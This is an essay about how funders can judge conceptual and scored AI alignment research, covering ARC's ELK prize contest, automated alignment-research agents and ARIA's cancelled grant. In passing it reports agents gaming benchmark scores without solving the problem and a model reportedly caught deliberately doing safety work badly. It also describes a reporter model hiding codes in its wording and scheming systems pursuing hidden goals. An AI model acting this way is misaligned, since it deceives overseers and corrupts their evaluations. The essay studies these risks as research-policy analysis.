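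The next proposal is to reward answers that help another AI system, for instance in guessing what is going on inside the first one. Random answers shouldn't help much with that, but the reporter could hide a code in its choice of words. Limiting it to "yes" and "no", and requiring its answers to be consistent, makes this harder. It could still hide a code in its answers to questions that people can't check, such as questions about the dark side of the moon. With 20 such questions, it could send any of about a million messages without contradicting itself. Banning questions unrelated to the vault isn't enough, because people may also be unable to check whether someone has tampered with the cameras, and the reporter could make that answer part of its code.

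At this point the proposal has failed, and anyone who follows the argument can see why, even if they don't agree that the problem is important. The exchange required no experiments and produced a list of failed ideas that a funder can read, with the reason each one fails.

The method gives weaker evidence of success. A proposal may survive only because nobody has thought of the right counterexample. It may also fail in a case that would never arise, and ARC says its cases may or may not come up in practice. ARC accepts this because it wants methods that work however neural networks turn out to behave. In *My research methodology*, Christiano says he aims to find training methods for which nobody can tell a plausible story of disaster. People can disagree about what is plausible, so the method still needs judgement. ARC wasn't sure that one of its counterexamples, to a proposal for compressing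 what the system knows, was computationally feasible.

### What the prizes bought

In early 2022 ARC turned this game into a contest. *Prizes for ELK proposals* promised at least $5,000 for any strategy that survived every counterexample published so far, even if a new one would defeat it immediately. Entrants didn't have to solve the whole problem, so a few weeks' thinking could win a prize. The top prize of $50,000 was for a promising idea that ARC hadn't considered, or one that could be defeated only with a new idea.

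ARC received 197 proposals. None won the top prize, but ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, averaging about $7,800, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

ARC learned less from the entries than their number suggests. Its *ELK prize results* says that several contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but that most explored approaches it had already considered. The list of winners puts 16 entries under the single strategy of making the reporter useful to another AI system. A funder who wanted only new ideas might have been disappointed, but ARC had also wanted to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing, and dozens of entrants cleared its bar.

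Skill at the game also gave some evidence of ability that didn't depend on an entrant's reputation or favourite theory. Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, won a prize for a strategy based on cause and effect. He had co-written the paper on probabilities that respect logic, which had not impressed the outside reviewers in 2016. The winners also included an insider, Holden Karnofsky, who had helped make Open Philanthropy's decision on MIRI and won under two strategies.

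The rules were fairly precise, but ARC still had to make what it called "fuzzy judgment calls". For instance, it gave only an honourable mention to proposals that failed because a reporter could hide a code in its wording, since it thought such codes would almost always be possible. It gave full prizes if the code had to rely on questions that people can't check, because that required a further pessimistic assumption about the world. ARC admitted that its standards had varied between the two halves of the contest, and warned that failing to win did not consistently indicate a proposal's value.

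### From honest answers to estimated averages

Carlsmith points out that some conceptual work eventually becomes testable by experiment, including early proposals for debate between AI systems. A funder could pay a team to turn a vague problem into a testable one. ARC's later work comes close to this, and it shows how much a question can change in the process.

After the contest, ARC published *Formalizing the presumption of independence* and described the open problem named in the title as central to ARC's approach to eliciting latent knowledge. Suppose a model does something catastrophic only if two internal conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in 1,000. If the conditions have no known connection, a reasonable first estimate is that both hold for one input in a million. If someone discovers that the same inputs tend to trigger both, the estimate should rise, perhaps as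 far as one in 1,000. ARC was looking for general rules for making and revising such estimates.

Ordinary testing is bad at finding rare events. If a model shows a behaviour on one in a million inputs, a tester has to run the model on about three million inputs to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour even once. An estimate based on how the model works could avoid the need for so many runs.

ARC's research now has a much clearer target. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC aims to estimate how often a model will cause catastrophe. It wants an estimator that works even on models that seem designed to fool it, and plans to train a model until its estimated rate of catastrophe is acceptably small. ARC's "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that, for any network architecture and any level of precision, some method based on examining how the network works can estimate its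 behaviour at least as well as running it on random inputs.

A network with a single unit shows the idea. The unit doubles positive inputs and gives zero for all others, and the inputs follow the standard bell curve. The average output is 2/√(2π), or about 0.80, which anyone can calculate from the design without running the network. An estimate from sampling, which means running the network on random inputs, would typically be off by about 0.01 with 10,000 inputs, and halving that error would take four times as many. The calculation is far harder for a large network because the units affect one another through many layers. ARC counts among its best results an algorithm that estimates the average output of multilayer perceptrons, simple networks built from layers of such units. It says that its methods often far outperform sampling.

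A funder could now set a measurable milestone, such as matching the accuracy of 10,000 samples on eight-layer networks by December, with no more computing power than the sampling uses. Nobody could have written that milestone in 2021, because ARC needed several years of conceptual work to make it possible.

The test keeps part of the original question, since ARC still wants to learn about a model from its internals because behaviour can mislead. But estimating how often a model causes a catastrophe requires a definition of catastrophe that a computer can apply. If that definition relies on what the cameras show, the thief who tampers with them could again go undetected. The basic form of the principle also concerns average performance over random networks, while the models that worry people are trained. ARC could prove the principle and still not know how to get an honest answer about whether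 the diamond is still there.

The change may still be reasonable, since solving a neighbouring problem is often the best way to approach a hard one. But good results on the new test could hide a lack of progress on the old question. A funder could guard against this by asking the team to write down, before the results come in, what would remain unsolved if the test went perfectly.

### Few judges, with views of their own

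All these methods depend on people who understand the work, and there aren't many. Open Philanthropy had particular trouble finding an outside reviewer for MIRI's paper on theorem provers. The reviewer it chose guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. More people could judge the paper than could have written it, but probably not many more. The shortage will matter more if AI systems start producing conceptual papers with errors that only a specialist would notice.

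The people best qualified to judge conceptual work are often close to it. Among Open Philanthropy's advisers, Christiano had thought about these topics the longest and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the alignment problem more deeply than the others. He had also collaborated with MIRI before, and Open Philanthropy chose newer papers partly to avoid a conflict of interest. A panel that excluded everyone with such connections would lose much of its expertise.

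Reviewers also have strong opinions about how AI will develop. Suppose two reviewers agree that a paper solves a fifth of some problem, but one thinks the problem has a 5% chance of ever arising and the other thinks 50%. Their estimates of the paper's value will differ tenfold, and reading it more carefully won't bring them closer. Soares thought something similar explained most of his differences with Open Philanthropy's advisers. He believed that aligning advanced AI would be very hard without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and that basic research could influence which kind of AI came first. The advisers were less convinced of both.

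On its review form, Open Philanthropy sensibly asked advisers first whether the obstacle was real, and then how far the paper would go towards overcoming it if it was. An adviser who answers "no" to the first question can still give a useful answer to the second, and the funder can decide for itself how likely the obstacle is to be real.

No review form can cleanly separate knowledge from taste. Soares said that choosing which loose thread to pull was very much a matter of mathematical intuition, and that such intuitions are hard to pass on. In comments he wrote before the reviews, Yudkowsky said he expected useful safety ideas to have simple cores that take three paragraphs to explain, and most reviewers to feel they could have thought of them themselves. He regarded MIRI's harder proofs as a sign that it was still confused. Yet the outside reviewers had to say how hard it would be for someone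 else to derive similar results. If Yudkowsky is right, a difficult proof earns more credit on that question than the simple idea that eventually replaces it.

This is partly true, since good concepts often look obvious once somebody has stated them. The view is also convenient for researchers, because it means that neither an easy result nor a reviewer's indifference counts against their work. A funder who accepts it needs other evidence that the team isn't fooling itself.

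### What a funder can check anyway

Some of that evidence is visible to people who can't judge the theory. A funder can compare how a team states its problem at the start and end of a year, and see whether the later statement rules out more. In 2021 ARC described its main contribution as many possible approaches and a more precise account of why the problem is hard. By the time of the contest, it could list nine features of the difficult cases, such as tampering that no later action would reveal. Anyone with a new idea could check it against that list. Writing such a list is also a practical way to make an illegible problem legible, as Dai asks. But more detail doesn't always make a problem clearer, because a team can add definitions for years without excluding anything.

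A funder can also ask which ideas a team has given up, and why. ARC's published counterexamples show this well. A team that has abandoned nothing in two years has either been very lucky or hasn't tested its ideas. But a team can also refute ideas it never believed in. Forecasts like Soares's could help a funder spot this. If researchers assign probabilities to their ideas in January, the funder can check in December whether they dropped any they had rated highly.

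Use by other researchers is harder to fake. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes how another group took up ARC's problem of finding out what a trained model believes without simply asking it. This shows that outsiders could understand the problem and work on it, but not that the problem is the right one, since researchers follow fashions. Such use is stronger evidence when the researchers belong to another school of thought or stand to lose if the idea is wrong.

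Finally, a funder can ask researchers to say in advance what would make them stop, and later compare that with what they do. In an unusually frank account of MIRI's failed project, Soares explained that progress was too slow given how soon he expected advanced AI and how hard he thought alignment was. But MIRI kept most of that research secret, so outsiders can't tell which of his three possible causes was to blame, or avoid repeating the mistake. A funder that pays for several years of conceptual work could at least require a written account of what the team tried, even if only a few trusted readers see it.

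## Whether AI systems that do the scorable research change the balance

Scored research is the easiest kind to hand over to AI systems, because a computer can check a score while few people can judge conceptual work. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported that AI systems could already do some scored research quickly and cheaply. This changes a funder's choice between the jailbreak team and the team that studies goals, because AI systems are now a cheap alternative to the jailbreak team.

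### Nine agents and one number

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* on nine AI agents that studied an alignment problem, how to train a strong model when its only supervisor is a weaker one. This stands in for a problem people may face later, supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Each agent was a copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and could propose ideas, run experiments and post its findings for the others to read.

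In the main test, the models judged which of two chatbot replies was better. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered:

*(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)*

The teacher's figure is the weak model's accuracy, and the student's is the strong model's accuracy after training on the weak model's answers. The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers instead. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that is right 75% of the time scores 0.75.

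Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. *Takes on automating alignment* suggests that people could have beaten the agents if they had run as many experiments. That may be true, but much of what a funder would be buying is the ability to run that many experiments at $22 an hour.

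The methods worked less well elsewhere. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the experiment, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on maths problems and 0.47 on code. The second best scored 0.75 on maths and made the results on code worse. The researchers also tried one method in production training on Claude Sonnet 4, but the gain of 0.5 points was within the noise. The summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, and they suspect that their trial was set up badly. So the best method may still work in production.

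Anthropic chose this problem because it has a single, objective measure of success, and acknowledges that most alignment problems are much less neat.

### Ten kinds of misbehaviour

In a follow-up that August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents to reduce ten failures that developers already worry about in chatbots, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, using a small open model.

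The agents had to close the gap between the model's original results and perfect ones on three to five benchmarks at once. Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, which lowers the score more than an ordinary average would when a method does poorly on one benchmark. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third scores 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 57%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero.

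Anthropic reported that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, their top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The number of benchmarks may help explain why these results were better than April's, since agents' gains didn't generalise when they worked on only one benchmark.

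Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and the human ideas closed 20%. Those averages overstate the agents' lead, because their best method did only 20% better than the best human one. The researchers also could not revise their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods and kept the best. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

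Picking the best of many attempts raises the score even if no method is better than the rest. Suppose that 150 methods would all close exactly half of the gap, and that each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of three points. The best would appear to close about 58% of the gap, compared with about 55% if there were only ten methods. A given score is therefore weaker evidence when a team can make more attempts, and a milestone written for people who can make only a few may be too easy for a team with agents. A fresh test of the winner, like the unseen benchmark, removes most of this error.

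In both experiments, some agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, and the researchers threw those results out.

In the most ambitious trial, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours training an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap across the ten failures. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. Chen and colleagues warn that the result doesn't apply to alignment as a whole, since they measured only the failures they were trying to fix. The blog version of their report has the more confident title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but it too points out that some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and agents that work by improving scores can't address those.

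### Spending the savings

The hypothetical jailbreak team promised to cut the share of successful attacks from 30% to 5% in a year, closing 83% of the gap to zero. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, so running five agents for 48 hours would cost about $960, excluding hardware. The agents might well miss the target, especially on a large commercial model, but a funder should now try them before paying a team's salaries for a year.

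One conclusion is that scarce money and people should move to research that has no score. Wen and colleagues argue that time spent on well-specified problems takes time away from "the vaguer, riskier bets that most need human judgment", and that handing such problems to agents would free people for those bets. David Africa, who also writes about automating alignment research, thinks the field should stop funding the capacity to carry out experiments and invest heavily in researchers with good taste. He thinks AI can suggest ways to make a vague concern precise, but can't yet judge whether the precise version captures the right concern. The team that studies goals needed that judgement when its second draft of a milestone reduced goal stability to a questionnaire.

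Falling costs justify moving money from scored projects to conceptual research only if useful scored projects run out. Suppose a funder with £10 million a year spends £6 million on 20 scored projects, at £300,000 each, and £4 million on conceptual research. If AI agents cut the cost of a scored project to £30,000, the same 20 projects cost £600,000, which leaves £9.4 million for conceptual research. But at the new price, another 200 scored projects may be worth funding. They would cost £6 million and leave £3.4 million for conceptual research, which is less than before.

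How soon scorable problems run out depends on how many good measures there are. Some people therefore draw the opposite conclusion, that better measures may be the best investment if agents can work at scale on anything that has a score. Wen and colleagues also make this argument in the same report. They expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

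Others want to build such measures on a large scale. In November 2026, frmsaul's *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* proposed one big benchmark of safety research tasks, so that AI companies would compete to build the best assistant for safety researchers. The benchmark might also expose a model that deliberately does such work badly. According to frmsaul, OpenAI has caught its model GPT-6 Astra doing this. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* makes a similar case for auditing, the work of checking whether a model is aligned. Researchers who try to make AI systems run faster have imperfect measures, but their agreement on what counts as progress helps them organise their work.

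Scored research might also help with research that can't be scored. Wen and colleagues hope that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would let people train agents to judge research that has no clear test of success. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, also expects automated experiments to help a great deal with automating conceptual work. This is close to Christiano's view that work on legible problems prepares people for less legible ones. But such progress requires methods that transfer to very different tasks, and the best method from April lost half its score when it moved from chat to code.

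The two conclusions are partly compatible. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) does not see speeding up the automation of alignment experiments as a priority, because it requires much the same abilities as automating AI research in general. But he thinks the prospect of automated experiments makes it more valuable to specify what they should measure, and he counts designing measures as conceptual work. On that view, a funder who wants better measures and a funder who wants more conceptual research would pay for many of the same projects.

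They would still disagree about conceptual work that doesn't produce a measure. If the team that studies goals gave up its distinction between beliefs and goals, other researchers could drop the tests that rely on it, but a fund for new measures would have paid for work that produced none. It is also hard to imagine a benchmark coming out of most of the philosophical problems on Wei Dai's list.

### Ten papers and one assumption

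More scored results could also make people overconfident. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that AI agents could produce a convincing but badly wrong case that a new system is safe, even if none of the agents is trying to deceive anyone. Its main concern is tasks that lack clear criteria and that people systematically misjudge.

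Judging what a proxy shows is one task that is hard to supervise. Developers can't safely give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm, so they test its honesty or study weaker models instead. They then have to judge how well those results predict what the powerful system would do. Combining evidence is just as hard to supervise, because several results may share a mistake that nobody has noticed.

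Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers, each offering evidence that a system is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is initially a 50% chance that the system is scheming, and that each paper has a 90% chance of a reassuring result if it isn't and a 30% chance if it is. If all ten results are reassuring and independent, the chance of scheming falls to about one in 59,000.

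Now suppose all ten papers rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, each paper has a 90% chance of a reassuring result whatever the system is like. Under these assumptions, the chance of scheming is about 9%. Ten more papers based on the same theory would leave it at 9%, but a reader who thought all 20 were independent would put it below one in three billion.

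AI agents that do safety research could make mistakes in it more common and harder to catch. Copies of one model are likely to share errors, and training on human approval favours the errors that people are least likely to notice. Reviewers will also have more to read. In most sciences, later experiments correct a mistaken belief, but developers who trust a mistaken safety assessment may release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

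Chen and colleagues' results include a mild example of a pattern that appears only when findings are considered together. They rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities. On a test of following instructions, scores fell under the winning methods for all ten failures, and for five of them the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. Each drop was within its margin of error, so every method passed. But ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be chance, so the methods probably did some damage. Chen and colleagues publish these figures and say that their check can rule out only a collapse. If agents had written thousands of papers, somebody would still have to spot such patterns across them.

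Bowkis and colleagues argue that people could be misled, but they don't measure how often this would happen. In the Anthropic experiments, people still chose the problems and decided what the results meant. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to take over more of that work, until the people involved resemble a funder evaluating the results of a grant. They also list allocating resources between lines of research as a task that is hard to supervise. If agents begin to design the measures too, a flaw in one measure will affect all the research that tries to improve scores on it, which is a reason not to leave the search for better measures to agents alone.

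The warning is a reason to pay someone to find out which assumptions a body of scored results shares. That work has no obvious score, and the need for it grows with every scored result that AI agents produce. The warning doesn't automatically favour conceptual research, since ten essays can share an assumption as easily as ten experiments.

### Where AI has led other scientists

AI tools may also affect which problems people choose to study. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI methods, and it identified about 311,000. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations.

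Hao and colleagues compared the range of topics by representing each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They took samples of papers and measured the distance from the centre of each sample to its farthest paper. This distance was typically 4.63% shorter for research that used AI. Papers that cited the same paper that used AI also cited one another 22% less often, which suggests that many people were working on the same popular topics without building on each other's results.

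Research was most concentrated where data was plentiful, and funding priority had almost nothing to do with it. This weakens the case for blaming funders for the streetlight effect. Scientists with a tool that needs data seem instead to have gone where the data was and been well rewarded for it.

The 4.63% is a difference between papers that used AI and papers that didn't, so it doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed by that much. Hao and colleagues can't firmly establish what caused the difference, and most of the AI in their data is older than large language models. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) also argues that AI pushes scientists towards problems they can quantify. But its evidence on this point comes from Hao and colleagues, so the two papers aren't independent evidence.

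After the release of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structure of proteins, basic research shifted toward neglected proteins. In 2021, researchers gained access to hundreds of thousands of predicted structures. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure then grew by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins whose structure was already known. They found no such shift in early drug development. AlphaFold made neglected proteins easier to study by supplying missing information, and a good new measure might do the same for a neglected safety problem.

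Anthropic's agents tended to converge on similar ideas. In April, agents without assigned starting points did so quickly, and made much less progress than agents that each began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion. In August, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy used the same published technique, although that time more varied ideas weren't associated with higher scores. Anyone who runs agents can easily give them different starting points, but persuading people to leave a project that is working for them is much harder, as the players who could see a ruby showed.

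### The grant that ARIA cancelled

A funder may also decide that it no longer needs to pay for a piece of scored research. In November 2025, ARIA explained why it had stopped selecting a recipient for its £18 million machine-learning grant. David Dalrymple, who directed the Safeguarded AI programme, said every leading AI model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the capabilities ARIA wanted would soon arrive "by default", so a team dedicated to them would add much less.

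The decision was quick. Dalrymple mentioned to two colleagues that they would probably choose no winner, and one of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, asked what would happen if they just stopped. Dalrymple hadn't realised this was possible so late in the process. He agreed to stop, and so did the chief executive.

ARIA dropped this path before it had agreed any milestones. Waiting for them wouldn't have helped much, because a milestone shows whether a result has arrived, not whether the grant was needed to produce it. Suppose a capability has a 70% chance of existing by the end of 2027 if ARIA funds it. The grant adds 60 percentage points if the chance without it is 10%, but only 10 points if that chance is 60%. The team would be equally likely to meet its milestone in both cases. The forecast of general AI progress on ARIA's application form came closer to addressing whether the grant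 was needed.

By May 2026, ARIA had moved the £18 million to its tools for mathematical assurance, which are meant to help AI agents produce proofs and help people check what those proofs establish. ARIA expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions behind them. It recognises that people still have to examine these carefully and judge what to check.

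Dalrymple was acting on a forecast, and if the capabilities arrive late, ARIA will have lost time that a dedicated team could have used. The grant also had a purpose that progress in AI doesn't serve by default. According to the *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call*, ARIA wanted the winning non-profit to set new standards for the governance and security of an organisation that develops AI.
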